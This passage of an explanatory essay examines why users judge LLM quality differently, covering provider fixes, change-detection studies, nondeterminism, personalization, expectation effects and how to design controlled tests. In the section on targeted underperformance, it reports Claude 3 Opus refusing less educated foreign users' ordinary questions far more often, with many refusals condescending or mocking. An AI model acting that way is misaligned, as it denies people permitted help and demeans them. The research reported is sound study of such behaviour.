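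Later cases come with less explanation. In May 2026, OpenAI investigated reports that GPT-5.5 had got worse and applied a fix about eight hours after announcing the investigation, according to the status timeline in Pingoru's *GPT5.5 Performance Degradation* (2026). Editor J's *GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7* quotes Sottiaux as writing that two issues "could explain" about 48 hours of reduced capability in Codex. OpenAI didn't say what the issues were.

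The same thing happened with GPT-6 Astra in September. Users received it enthusiastically, but within days they were complaining that it had become less intelligent, which Chinese users call 降智. According to 财闻's *OpenAI Codex产品负责人：已修复Astra多项质量问题，今日午夜前将重置* (2026), Sottiaux said on 12 September that the team had found and fixed several defects. Three days later, 快科技's *OpenAI着手修复GPT-6 Astra降智问题* (2026) reported that an app update had eased the problem but not ended it. It also relayed claims that OpenAI was sending many requests from Chinese-speaking users to weaker models.

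OpenAI confirmed in its reply that there were defects, but the claim about weaker models is much less certain. 快科技 recommends a web page that prompts the model for random numbers and uses them to guess which model it is, since each model produces them in its own pattern. This test may well distinguish some models, but a different system prompt or effort setting might also change the numbers. People who already suspect a problem are also the most likely to run the test and post the result.

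### Watching from outside

Arguments about secret changes go back at least to 2023, when Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou compared the March and June versions of GPT-4 in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* The share of GPT-4's programs that ran exactly as submitted fell from 52% to 10%, which many people took as proof of decline. Critics, including the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, pointed out that the June version had started putting formatting marks around its code, which the test counted as failures without checking whether the code was right. Hankache and colleagues' quiz had a similar problem. OpenAI had also labelled the two GPT-4 versions as different, so the comparison provides little evidence about whether a model can change while its label stays the same.

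Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, tested for that directly. Every hour, they sent the single letter "x" to 189 API endpoints (an endpoint is one model as served by one company) and asked for one token in reply. These endpoints also report the logarithms of the probabilities of the likeliest tokens. The numbers wobble from one request to the next, so the researchers averaged them over 24 requests and compared that with the next 24. If aᵢ and bᵢ are the two averages for token i, and there are n tokens, the difference is

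S = (|a₁ − b₁| + |a₂ − b₂| + … + |aₙ − bₙ|) / n

In a made-up example, three tokens have averages of −0.5, −1.5 and −3.0 on one day and −2.0, −0.5 and −4.0 on the next. The absolute differences are 1.5, 1.0 and 1.0, so S is about 1.17. The researchers reported a change only if S was above 1 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average for that endpoint.

In just over four months, the researchers found 37 suspected changes, an average of 0.86 per endpoint per year. Of these, 34 involved open-weight models, which anyone can download, so many companies serve them. At the average rate, OpenAI's 19 endpoints would have had about six changes in that period, but the researchers found none. They didn't test Anthropic's models. When they asked four companies about earlier suspected changes, two didn't reply and two declined to give details.

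A later study, *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026), detected changes using only the text of the replies. The researchers looked for inputs where, at temperature zero, two tokens are almost exactly tied as the model's most likely output. Even a tiny change to the model tends to break the tie, so one of the two answers stops appearing. They monitored 53 endpoints for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. One was confirmed by the public change log of Together AI, which on 29 January had begun sending requests for one Mistral model to a different one with twice as many weights. A developer who kept using the old name after that date would have been using a different model.

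Both methods can detect that something changed, but not whether it got worse. They can detect even a single step of extra training, which no user would notice. In one case, the probabilities stayed the same and only the text of the tokens changed, probably because of a trivial update to the software that turns numbers back into words.

Other trackers measure quality directly by giving an agent real programming tasks every day. MarginLab started one for Claude Code after Anthropic's 2025 postmortem, using problems from SWE-Bench-Pro. FeedBagel's *Independent Performance Tracker for Claude Code Opus 4.6 on SWE-Bench-Pro* quotes the tracker's aim of detecting statistically significant drops. The tracker began with 50 tasks a day. At that size, if the true success rate is 55%, chance alone will move a day's score by up to 14 points in either direction on 19 days out of 20. The tracker could therefore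 detect a very large drop within a day, but it would struggle to detect smaller ones. It would also have missed the bug in idle sessions, unless someone had designed it to stop work for an hour.

Brown's *I tracked Claude Code and Codex pass-rates for 95 days* reports a significant drop. Claude Code with Opus 4.7 solved about 65% of tasks in its first weeks and about 52% on the latest day, while Codex stayed between 54% and 58% through three model versions. The drop may be real, but 95 daily checks at the usual 5% threshold should produce nearly five false alarms on average. The 52% also comes from a single day, and Brown advises readers not to trust one bad day. Brown sells a service for switching between models, which is more attractive if models decline without warning.

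### Do providers cut quality when demand is high?

Many users believe that companies quietly serve a cheaper version of the model at busy times. Anthropic has repeatedly denied this. Its 2025 postmortem says that it never reduces quality because of demand, time of day or server load. The status notice quoted by Willison (2025) that September and the April 2026 account both deny that it does so intentionally. OpenAI's Codex report doesn't address the question, although its team checked whether time of day, among other factors, was linked to how many users kept using Codex.

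The two postmortems support part of the denial. They give dates, models and mechanisms, and they describe embarrassing mistakes that a company hiding a deliberate policy might prefer not to discuss. But they can't show that no such policy exists, because the evidence for that is inside the company.

They also show that the denial covers less than it seems to. In March 2026, Anthropic knowingly chose a default setting that it had found slightly less intelligent in its own tests, because it was faster and made users' allowances last longer. Users who kept the default got worse answers because of a deliberate decision, even if demand had nothing to do with it. Nolan reports widespread speculation that demand was a factor, since Anthropic was having outages and had tightened its limits at peak hours. Those problems gave Anthropic a motive, but they don't prove that demand influenced the decision.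 In August 2025, a change in how the servers shared their load did lower quality for many people, but by accident.

Load can also affect answers because servers process many users' requests together in batches, and the size of the batch slightly changes the rounding in the calculations. At a busy moment, the model may therefore choose a different word and go on to give a different answer, though there is no obvious reason why it would usually be a worse one.

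The outside trackers can't settle whether quality depends on demand. Chauvin and colleagues' hourly study compared each 24 hours with the next, so a model that got worse every afternoon and recovered every night would have looked stable. Their later study sampled each endpoint only once a day. Both studies looked at the first token of a reply, which might not change if a provider let the model reason for less time. They also tested APIs, whereas most of the complaints concern Claude Code, Codex and ChatGPT, where the company also controls the harness. For those products, the claim that quality doesn't depend on demand is still based on the providers' own statements.

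## Why do users judge an unchanged model differently?

Several complaints about Claude Code and Codex proved justified. But two people, or one person on different days, can also reach opposite conclusions about a service that hasn't changed. Chance alone can cause this, and its effect is easier to calculate than those of the other causes.

### Identical requests, different answers

The user in the earlier example made ten requests a day, each with a 70% chance of success, and got nine or ten good answers on about one day in seven. After a day like that, the next one has at least an 85% chance of being worse. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. It is normal for a disappointing day to follow an excellent one, even if the model is the same on both days.

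Laban and colleagues found that some chance remains even at temperature zero, where the software always picks the most likely token. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 article from the AI company Thinking Machines, explains why. The company's researchers sent the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to the model Qwen3-235B 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. The answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City", and more differences appeared later.

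The cause is rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and has to add 1,230, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,230 + 4, it rounds 1,234 to 1,230, and adding the second 4 gives 1,230 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it then adds 8 to 1,230 and rounds 1,238 to 1,240.

The size of the batch of requests that a server is handling can change a model's output, because the server's software splits up long sums differently for batches of different sizes, which can change the rounding. Other users' requests can therefore affect which of two nearly tied tokens the model writes, although no text leaks from one user to another. Many engineers had blamed the variation on chips that do many calculations at once and finish them in an unpredictable order, but Thinking Machines showed that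 repeating one such calculation on the same chip gives exactly the same result every time.

The researchers rewrote the calculations so that the order of addition no longer depended on the batch, and all 1,000 answers came out the same. In a speed test on a smaller model, the faster of two versions of this fix increased the time for a job from 26 seconds to 42.

Both birthplaces are correct, so answers can differ in wording without differing in quality. The variation matters on tasks the model gets right only some of the time.

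### Why restarts look better than they are

Suppose a model succeeds at 60% of tasks, whatever is in its context. A user gives it 100 tasks and opens a new chat only when the first attempt fails. Forty first attempts fail, and the model then succeeds at 24 of those tasks in a new chat. For those 40 tasks, the user sees no successes in the old chats and 24 in the new ones, and would almost certainly conclude that a fresh start helps.

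But the user picked those 40 tasks because the old sessions had failed at them. The new sessions should be compared with second attempts in the old sessions, which would also have succeeded 24 times. The user never sees those successes because they have already left the old sessions.

Waiting longer before restarting makes the contrast more striking. At the same success rate, about six tasks in 100 fail three times in a row, and a new chat then solves about four of those six. Three failures followed by an immediate success feels like strong evidence that the new chat is better, although both chats were equally likely to succeed on each attempt.

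Comparing the success rate of restarts with the user's overall success rate is also a mistake, but in the opposite direction, because real tasks differ in difficulty. Suppose the model succeeds 90% of the time on half the tasks and 30% of the time on the other half, which still averages 60%. Of the 40 failures in 100 tasks, 35 will be on the hard ones. If restarting makes no difference, a second attempt will succeed on only 15 of those 40, or 37.5%. If new chats solved 20 of them, that would suggest restarting helps, even though 50% is below the user's usual rate.

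This example is a calculation, not a measurement of how people restart, and it doesn't show that restarts are useless. Suresh and colleagues gained 2 to 12 points by removing a model's old replies, in a test that scored every conversation and not just the failures. The user in the example looks only at failures, and so sees a jump from 0 to 60%. Restarting could easily have a real benefit that is much smaller than it feels.

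### The same question from different people

The context includes stored memories and anything users say about themselves, so two people who ask one model the same question may be giving it different inputs. Someone who repeats a question a month later may also be giving the model a different input if their stored memories have changed.

Researchers usually test models by sending each question through an API with no history. *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations* (Wang, Ho and Koyejo, 2025) calls this offline evaluation and compares it with field evaluation, in which real users ask the questions from their own accounts. The researchers recruited 400 ChatGPT users and 400 Gemini users, who pasted 13 prompts into their chat apps and copied back the answers. The researchers also sent the prompts repeatedly to the same two models, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, through the API.

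Real users got more varied answers than API calls did to all nine prompts that asked for recommendations. When asked to suggest companies, the models named Tesla 93% of the time through the API and 35% in users' accounts. For one medical question with four options, users collectively received all four as answers, while the API calls never produced some of the wrong ones.

The researchers picked factual questions on which the models already wavered, so the spread on a typical question would be smaller. The chat apps also add system prompts and features that the API calls lacked, so personal information may not explain the whole difference. Each user asked each question only once, so the results better explain why two colleagues might disagree about a model than why one person finds it worse from one day to the next.

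To study how personal context affects answers, Wang and colleagues simulated ten users through the API by putting either someone's old chats or a description of the user before 514 exam questions. Scores varied more between simulated users than between repeated runs without this context. The difference was about as large as the 3.7-point gap between the first and fifth models on a public leaderboard. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored lower for every simulated user than in any run without the context. On 23% of the questions, GPT-4o mini given old chats produced at least one answer that had not appeared in ten runs without them. Ten more runs without the chats would also have produced some new answers, though, so the chats don't account for all of the 23%.

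Some users get worse answers because of who they appear to be. In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2026) put a short autobiography before multiple-choice questions and varied the writer's education, English proficiency and country. In one test, they used pairs of biographies with the same hobbies and nearly the same wording that differed only in education. The table shows the percentage of school science questions that three models from 2024 answered correctly.

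| Model | No biography | American, more educated | American, less educated | Iranian, more educated | Iranian, less educated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 96.2 | 95.4 | 96.2 | 96.0 | 95.4 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 95.6 | 94.1 | 91.7 | 94.8 | 69.3 |
| Llama 3 8B | 88.7 | 67.4 | 74.3 | 77.0 | 66.0 |

Claude's score fell 26 points when the user was a less educated Iranian and less than one point when the user was a more educated one. Part of the drop came from refusals, which counted as failures. Across all the experiments, Claude refused less educated foreign users almost 11% of the time, compared with 3.6% when it was given no biography of the user. The researchers read the refusals and judged 44% of those to less educated users condescending or mocking, and some imitated broken English.

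Llama's scores are harder to explain. It did much worse with all four of these biographies, but a lack of education can't be the whole reason, because its score fell more with the more educated American's biography than with the less educated one's. Extra text can't be the whole reason either, because Llama scored between 89.1% and 90.8% with six other biographies, adapted from those of real PhD students, which was slightly better than with no biography. GPT-4's scores hardly changed in this test, though they fell two or three points on the science questions with another set of biographies of less educated people.

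The biographies were also blunt. For some, the researchers asked GPT-4 to describe someone "very uneducated" who "speaks poor English". The questions that followed all used the same standard wording, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when a user just makes grammatical mistakes. It most closely resembles real use when an assistant stores a description of its user and adds it to every new chat, so restarting wouldn't remove it.

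### What people expect to see

Two users may rate equally good answers differently. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (Morabito, McDonald and colleagues, 2026), 162 people each worked with one of six GPT or Claude models after reading a page about it. The page described the model they were really using for a third of them, a better model for another third, and a worse one for the rest. Each person then used the model to produce an image, a message to a recruiter and some funny acronyms.

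Before starting, people given a flattering description of the model rated its intelligence 5.46 out of 7, while those given an unflattering one rated it 4.79. The gap narrowed after three tasks but did not close, even though the people given the flattering description were using weaker models on average. Their models were weaker because the best model couldn't be oversold and the worst couldn't be undersold.

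The quality of the finished work depended on the model people actually used, and the model's description had no significant effect. Quality also did not predict how a person's opinion of the model changed. Better predictors were whether the model had met their expectations and whether they had become more confident working with it. However, GPT-5 graded the work, and its scores correlated only weakly (0.30) with those of human raters, who agreed with each other no better. Such a noisy measure could hide a modest link between quality and opinion.

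The description may also have affected how people worked. On the acronym task, people who expected a strong model sent more and shorter messages, and what they submitted was about twice as close to the model's wording. Some of that could be because they had a weaker model and needed more attempts. If expectations do change how people write their requests, they also change the context, which makes it hard to separate judging a model differently from using it differently.

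Klesel and Messer (2026), in *Good for the Planet, Bad for Me?*, let people choose between a five-star model and a three-star model that was said to use less energy. Both were GPT-4o mini. Those who chose the three-star model were less satisfied (a median of 5.33, against 6.00) and rated its quality lower, although they wrote a similar number of prompts, of similar length. But participants chose their own model, and people who care about energy use may be harder to please for other reasons.

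People's expectations of AI don't always affect how they judge it after using it. In *AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes*, von Felten, Müller and Schöning (2026) gave 28 students an ordinary computer mouse and, in two of three rounds, told them that AI was assisting it. The students expected to do better in those rounds, but they didn't click on targets any faster or more accurately, and afterwards they rated the mouse no easier to use. Perhaps people can feel immediately whether a mouse is helping, whereas the quality of a paragraph is a matter of opinion.

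Earlier experiments also conflict on whether belief alone changes results. In *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction* (2022), people who thought an AI was adapting word puzzles to them kept their high opinion of it after using it but made just as many errors. A follow-up, *AI enhances our performance, I have no doubt this one will do* (2023), reports that people worked faster and better with a fake AI, even when researchers had told them to expect poor results.

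All these experiments manipulated what people believed before they had used a product for long. Someone who has used a model for months and then reads online that it has got worse might plausibly start to notice faults that were always there, but this is a conjecture.

### Feeling faster while working slower

Speed should be easier to judge than quality. METR, a research organisation that studies what AI systems can do, tested this with 16 experienced programmers. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) had them list 246 real tasks in software projects they knew well, then randomly allowed or banned AI tools for each task. When AI was allowed, most used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

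Beforehand, the programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24%. Afterwards, they believed AI had cut their time by 20%, but it had increased it by 19%.

The 19% comes from the times the programmers themselves logged for each task, so their own records contradicted their overall impression. They could judge fairly well how long each task would take (their forecasts had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times), but they misjudged the AI's effect. Screen recordings show that with AI they spent less of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing prompts, waiting, checking the output and doing nothing. Some said the work took less effort, and easier work may seem quicker, but Becker and colleagues found no clear evidence that this explains the result.

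The trial compared work with and without AI rather than good and bad sessions. It still gives reason to be cautious about users' impressions, because the programmers were off by about 40 percentage points on something they had been recording throughout.

The 19% figure is out of date. In February, METR (2026) reported on a second trial, which began in August 2025 with newer tools. The ten programmers who returned from the first trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and 47 new ones took 4% less, though the margins of error on both estimates included a slowdown. METR considers these figures unreliable and thinks they probably understate the speedup. Many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI, and 30% to 50% said they had held back tasks they didn't want to risk having to do without it. The tasks where AI helped most were therefore the most likely to be missing from the trial.

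People's own estimates are much higher. In a survey of 349 technical workers that METR (2026) ran between February and April, the median respondent said AI had tripled their speed. METR's staff gave lower estimates of the value AI added than any other group, possibly because they knew about the first trial. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, finds a gap of about 70 percentage points between the highest self-reported gains and the lowest measured ones. Wishful thinking can't explain the whole gap, the review notes, because the studies also differ in their models, programmers and projects.

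METR's latest pilot, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), compared two models by measuring participants' work instead of asking how fast they felt. Researchers randomly gave participants either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6 and had them all speed up the same program. The difference between the models was large enough to see in the work itself, as those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours of active work to match what the others achieved in eight.

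### Harder tasks and sharper eyes

A user's standards and habits can also shift over months of use. Someone who comes to trust a model may give it harder work. Suppose the model succeeds at 90% of easy tasks and 40% of hard ones. A cautious beginner who gives it one hard task in every five will see it succeed 80% of the time. If three in every five are hard six months later, the success rate falls to 60% and the model seems to have got worse.

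Users may judge an unchanged model differently because they start giving it different tasks, but this is a conjecture, and the little evidence available doesn't settle it. Some of the programmers in METR's second trial said they now attempted different kinds of task with AI, choosing ones that suited its strengths, which would make the model look better. Users may also shift toward tasks that make it look worse.

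Another conjecture is that people judge answers in their own field more harshly because they notice mistakes that a beginner would miss. If so, a lawyer could find a model impressive in a session about plumbing and careless in a session about contracts. *Assessing LLM Response Quality in the Context of Technology-Facilitated Abuse* (2026) provides weak support from questions about stalking and harassment through phones and other devices. Ordinary participants did not find answers that experts had rated "perfect" any easier to act on than other answers. But only 22 answers had received that rating, too few to rule out a real difference.

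In the first METR trial, AI slowed the programmers down more on the tasks they knew best. They may have spotted more faults in its code, since they accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions overall. Or they may have been so quick at those tasks on their own that the AI had little to add.

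## How can the explanations be told apart?

A restart changes several things at once, so a better answer in a new chat doesn't show which change helped. To find out, a tester has to change one thing at a time and repeat each comparison often enough to rule out luck.

### What each explanation predicts

The table below starts from a poor answer late in a long session. A retry regenerates that answer from exactly the same history. Replying "that's wrong, try again" is a different test because it leaves the failed answer in the context. The next four rows compare the success rate with that of a plain retry. The last row compares scores on a fixed set of tasks, each given in a clean context, with earlier scores on the same tasks.

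| What changes | Task familiarity | Context pollution | Length effect | Service change | Chance or expectation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (retry in the same session) | Still poor | Still poor | Still poor | Still poor | Back to the usual rate |
| Restart with the request restated | No change | Better | Better | No change | No change |
| Replace the assistant's messages with filler of equal length | No change | Better | No change | No change | No change |
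| Remove the assistant's messages | No change | Better | Better | No change | No change |
| Recast the task in a familiar form | Better | No change | No change | No change | No change |
| Run a fixed task set on another date or through the API | No change | No change | No change | Different scores | No change |

These predictions are about averages over many attempts and assume that only one cause is acting. Restarting, which is what users do, can't separate pollution from length because it removes both, but comparing filler with removal can. If replacing the old replies with filler helps as much as removing them, their content did the harm. If only removal helps, the harm came from the amount of text.

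Li, Li and colleagues (2026) made nearly this comparison in *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, using 264 conversations in which the user gave the request in pieces. They replaced each of the model's earlier replies with the word "Acknowledged", either once or repeated to match the original length. Scores rose by 6.9 points with the short version and 6.8 with the long one, so length explains little of the harm in these fairly short conversations. But the effect varied widely by task. Across a larger set of 2,973 conversations, the short version raised scores by 22 points when the task was to issue commands to other software and lowered them by 13 points in programming, where the model apparently needed its earlier code.

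Several cells in the table have exceptions. A restart can fix a service fault if it moves the user to a different server, and it would have fixed Claude Code's bug in idle sessions. Removing the assistant's messages helps only if the model can answer without them. The familiar version of a task may also be easier. An app and an API often give somewhat different answers even when nothing has changed, because the app adds its own system prompt and harness. A sudden increase in that difference is therefore better evidence of a service change than the difference itself. Expectation has to be checked separately, by having someone rate the answers without knowing which session they came from.

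### One experiment in full

Questions in a real session often get harder, so comparing early answers with late ones isn't enough to tell the explanations apart. In *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning*, Şenol (2026) fixed the difficulty in advance. Three models had to track things like stock in several warehouses over 100 turns, with one question per turn. When the questions stayed easy, the models got 10–14% right after turn 20 with the full history, and 82–86% right when software replaced the history with a correct summary of the current state.

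Harder questions can't explain that gap. But the summary shortened the context, removed the model's old replies and supplied the right figures at once, and Şenol says the test doesn't show which of these changes helped. Separating their effects requires testing more conditions.

The design below is hypothetical. It uses 100 small programming tasks, each in a familiar version (Python) and a less familiar one (Erlang). For each version, the experimenters record a session in which a user explains the task over several messages and the model attempts it. They keep every session, whether it went well or badly. They then write one final message that states the whole request, and all four contexts end with it:

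- Clean: the final message alone.
- Filler: the recorded session with each of the assistant's replies replaced by neutral text of the same number of tokens, then the final message.
- Original: the recorded session unchanged, then the final message.
- Rebuilt: a short note of test results and confirmed facts from the session, which a person has checked, then the final message.

In this replay test, the model writes only the last answer, and everything before it stays fixed. Running each combination five times gives 100 × 2 × 4 × 5 = 4,000 answers. The model version, reasoning effort, system prompt and tools are the same throughout, and a script restores the project's files before every run. The runs are in random order so that any change the provider makes partway through affects all the conditions alike.

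Hidden tests decide whether a program works. If a program fails only because of something like its output format, two graders decide whether it does the job. They see the request and the program but not the history or the name of the condition. They can tell whether the program is written in Python or Erlang, but not whether the context was clean or polluted.

These results are invented:

| Success rate (%) | Clean | Filler | Original | Rebuilt |
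|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 90 | 88 | 78 | 91 |
| Erlang | 70 | 64 | 40 | 72 |

The effects are simple subtractions:

- Familiarity effect (Python minus Erlang, clean): 90 − 70 = 20 points.
- Length effect (clean minus filler): 90 − 88 = 2 points in Python and 70 − 64 = 6 in Erlang.
- Pollution effect (filler minus original): 88 − 78 = 10 points in Python and 64 − 40 = 24 in Erlang.
- Interaction (the difference between the two pollution effects): 24 − 10 = 14 points.

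The familiarity effect includes any extra difficulty of Erlang itself, as it did in the real studies of rare languages. The length effect includes any influence of the user's earlier messages, which stay in the filler context. The rebuilt context scores 13 points higher than the original in Python and 32 points higher in Erlang, which is the practical value of a good handover note. It scores only slightly higher than the clean context, so in this made-up case the old session contained little worth keeping beyond the request.

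Pollution does more damage when the task is unfamiliar, but the size of this interaction depends on the scale. Pollution lowers the success rate by 10 percentage points in Python and 24 in Erlang. The contrast is much smaller in odds. Python drops from about 7.3 successes per failure to 3.5, which is roughly a halving, and Erlang drops from 1.8 to 0.67, a cut of just over 60%.

Suppose a user worked in Python in a fresh chat on Monday and in Erlang in a messy one on Tuesday, and the success rate fell from 90% to 40%. Switching the language first and then adding the history attributes 20 of the 50 points to familiarity, 6 to length and 24 to pollution. Adding the history first attributes 2 to length, 10 to pollution and 38 to familiarity. Both are correct, because there's no single way to divide a drop among causes that interact.

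### Checking the test itself

Before trusting any of these differences, experimenters should run one condition twice under two labels. The two results should be nearly the same, and if they aren't, something other than the context is varying. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) calls this a null test and compares it to weighing the same object twice.

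Testers should also check that the test can detect a known harm. *Agentic Context Management* planted passages in old conversations and then removed them. Removing an empty passage changed the success rate by about 3 points, which could be chance. Removing a planted error raised it by 37 points, and removing a passage that contained the full request and the correct answer lowered it by 45.

The crossed experiment holds the service fixed, so it can't detect a service change. To detect one, the experimenters run the clean tasks again on another date with the same settings. An unchanged model name doesn't guarantee that the service is unchanged. Kaplan cites a study that tested ChatGPT-5 twice through the same API name, two months apart, and found that the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed.

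The settings matter because some changes show up only at certain levels of reasoning. Kaplan trained a small Qwen model on medical advice, three quarters of it subtly harmful. When the model reasoned before answering, it behaved like a version trained only on correct advice, but with reasoning switched off it behaved clearly worse. Kaplan measured conduct, such as whether a model refuses harmful requests, not competence. Still, a test at high effort could plausibly miss a decline that people have noticed at low effort.

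If another model grades the answers, its biases largely cancel out as long as they are the same for both dates. But the grading model can change too, so it is safest to save the first set of answers and grade both sets together, in random order.

### How many runs it takes

To compare two success rates p₁ and p₂ using independent runs, the number needed in each condition is about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

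The 1.96 limits false alarms in either direction to 5% when there is no real difference. The 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. Squaring their sum gives about 7.85.

Telling 70% from 50% therefore takes 7.85 × (0.21 + 0.25) / 0.04 ≈ 90.3, or 91 runs per condition. Telling 80% from 77% takes 7.85 × (0.16 + 0.1771) / 0.0009, or about 2,940 runs per condition. A common variant of the formula, which uses the average of the two rates to set the threshold for a false alarm, gives 93 and 2,943. Anthropic found a drop of about three points in one test of its word limits for Claude Code, which is too small for any individual user to have confirmed from ordinary work.

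Using the same tasks in both conditions lowers the number. Some tasks are harder than others, and in an unpaired comparison one condition may happen to get more of the hard ones. Subtracting the two scores for each task removes that source of noise. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the formula for n tasks with K runs of each task in each condition:

n = 7.85 × (ω² + σ₁²/K + σ₂²/K) / δ²

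Here δ is the average difference to be detected. The two σ² terms measure how much a single task's results vary from run to run in each condition, and ω² measures how much the true difference varies from task to task.

In this made-up example, the old history ruins some tasks and leaves others alone:

| Share of tasks | Success with a clean context | Success with the original history |
|---|---|---|
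| One quarter | 90% | 90% |
| One quarter | 90% | 50% |
| One quarter | 50% | 50% |
| One quarter | 50% | 10% |

The averages are again 70% and 50%. The difference is 0 for half the tasks and 40 percentage points for the rest, so ω² is 0.04, and each σ² is 0.17. With one run per task in each condition, n = 7.85 × (0.04 + 0.34) / 0.04 ≈ 74.6, or 75 tasks instead of 91. Five runs per task in each condition reduce this to 22 tasks but increase the runs per condition from 75 to 110, so extra runs are worthwhile mainly when good tasks are scarce.

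The savings can be much larger in practice. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, looked at HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. Without pairing, the scores of two typical models have to differ by about 11 points for the difference to be statistically significant. With pairing and averaging over many answers to each problem, 2 to 4 points is enough.

Repeated runs are misleading when people count each one as a separate piece of evidence. Someone who ran a single task from the table above 93 times in each condition would learn a lot about that task but, depending on the task, would confidently conclude either that old history is harmless or that it lowers performance by 40 points. None of the tasks shows the average drop of 20 points. Running ten tasks 50 times each is better but still doesn't give 500 independent results. Treating the runs as independent gives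 a margin of error of about 6 points, when the correct one is about 13.

Closely related tasks cause the same problem. Miller found that on one reading test, where many questions shared a passage, the correct standard error was three times the one calculated by treating the questions as independent. Kaplan wrote six paraphrases of each question and counted each set as one question. The Python library *evalci* (2026) handles both paired comparisons and repeated answers.

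When each task is run once under each condition, a paired comparison counts the tasks solved under only one of them. In a separate experiment, Şenol gave GPT-4o-mini 48 maths problems in pieces, with and without its own earlier replies in the context. It solved 12 problems only without the replies and two only with them. The other 34 had the same result both ways, so they provide no evidence about the difference. If the replies had no effect, each of the 14 problems with different results would be like a coin toss, and a split at least as uneven as 12 to 2 would occur 1.3% of the time. For Llama-4 Scout the split was 6 to 1, which would occur 12.5% of the time, so that result could easily be luck.

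Miller advises against setting the temperature to zero to cut the noise, because doing so changes the model being tested and can just move the noise elsewhere. Suppose a model's chances of getting various true-or-false questions right are spread evenly between 0 and 100%. At temperature zero, the model gets each question either always right or always wrong. The variance between runs disappears, but the variance between questions triples, and extra runs can't reduce it.

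If the tasks in the invented experiment vary as much as those in the last table, each comparison of two contexts within one language has a margin of error of about 6 points. The pollution effects of 10 and 24 points exceed that margin, but the length effects of 2 and 6 points could be zero. Detecting a 6-point effect reliably would take about 236 tasks. The interaction, estimated at 14 points, has a wider margin of about 9 points because it combines four averages instead of two, so the true interaction could be as small as about 5 points.

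### Where such tests go wrong

Users tend to improve a request when they restate it, and the better result is then attributed to the new chat. To rule this out, all four contexts in the experiment end with the same message. Rewording can also lose information. In *Agentic Context Management*, the researchers checked failed conversations and found that the simulated user's messages no longer contained enough information to solve three of 23 maths problems and six of 25 programming problems. They dropped those problems from every condition. Checking each condition separately would have favoured rebuilt contexts, which contain so few user messages that more of their failures would have been excluded.

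Filler can itself affect the model, as it did when one small model kept answering "Noted." It can also be the wrong length. Li and colleagues matched length by counting words, but when they checked one model's histories, the token counts differed substantially. The effects can also vary with the kind of filler. Zhang and colleagues put random words, web pages, gibberish or unrelated questions before test questions for GPT-5.4. The effects on individual questions had an average correlation of only 0.37 between types of filler on one test and 0.24 on another. Using two kinds of filler would show whether a result depends on which kind is used.

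Experiments that insert placeholder text can also change the model's instructions. When Huang and colleagues removed the assistant's replies, they added a system prompt that explained the placeholders and told the model to focus only on the latest message. The full-history condition had no such instruction, so the prompt could account for part of the difference between the two conditions.

A judge who reads the old conversation can be misled by it just as the model was. Huang and colleagues' main judge saw the whole conversation and mostly preferred answers written with the full history to those written without the assistant's replies. When the judge saw only the user's messages, it often rated both kinds of answer about equally. Those ratings may still be wrong, since some requests make no sense without the reply they refer to. It's better to give the judge a written statement of what the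 user wanted, or to use a test that needs no judge.

Testing only conversations that went wrong makes almost any treatment look good, for the same reason that restarts look better than they are. In Li and colleagues' data, on tasks with right or wrong answers, replacing the old replies turned 51% of the failed conversations into successes, but it also turned 15% of the successful ones into failures. Because there were more than twice as many successes as failures, the overall gain was under 6 percentage points. Some of the 51% would also have improved on a plain retry. To account for this, Li and colleagues regenerated the answers with nothing changed in 40 conversations with one model, and editing the history still helped.

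Small tests can also mislead even when they are well designed. In one run of the telecom support test in *Agentic Context Management*, GPT-5.4 scored 84.2% with the analyser's notes added, but its average over three runs was 47.4%. The researchers looked for a cause and didn't find one.

Finally, the software may hold or change things that the experimenter can't see. Stored memories, leftover files and automatic summaries can carry material into a supposedly clean context. Some settings also don't do what they appear to do. In the *Agentic Context Management* experiments, GPT-5 models silently replaced a temperature of 0 with 1. Şenol put the entire context into each request and switched off server-side memory, retrieval and prompt rewriting, so the saved records contain everything the model was given. This is much easier to do through an API than in a chat app.

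### A ten-minute version

A user can't run 4,000 answers but can avoid the worst mistakes. This version suits a task that takes the model less than a minute:

1. Write down what a good answer has to do, such as pass a particular test or include certain facts.
2. Write the whole request as one message, with exact error messages but without the assistant's theories.
3. In the old chat, send that message and regenerate the answer until there are four. Each one should start from the same history, so don't reply to any of them.
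4. Send the identical message in a new chat with memory switched off and the same model and effort setting, and again collect four answers.
5. Check all eight against the list from step 1, if possible after someone else has shuffled them.

A coding agent also needs its files restored before every attempt. Otherwise the second attempt starts from whatever the first one left behind.

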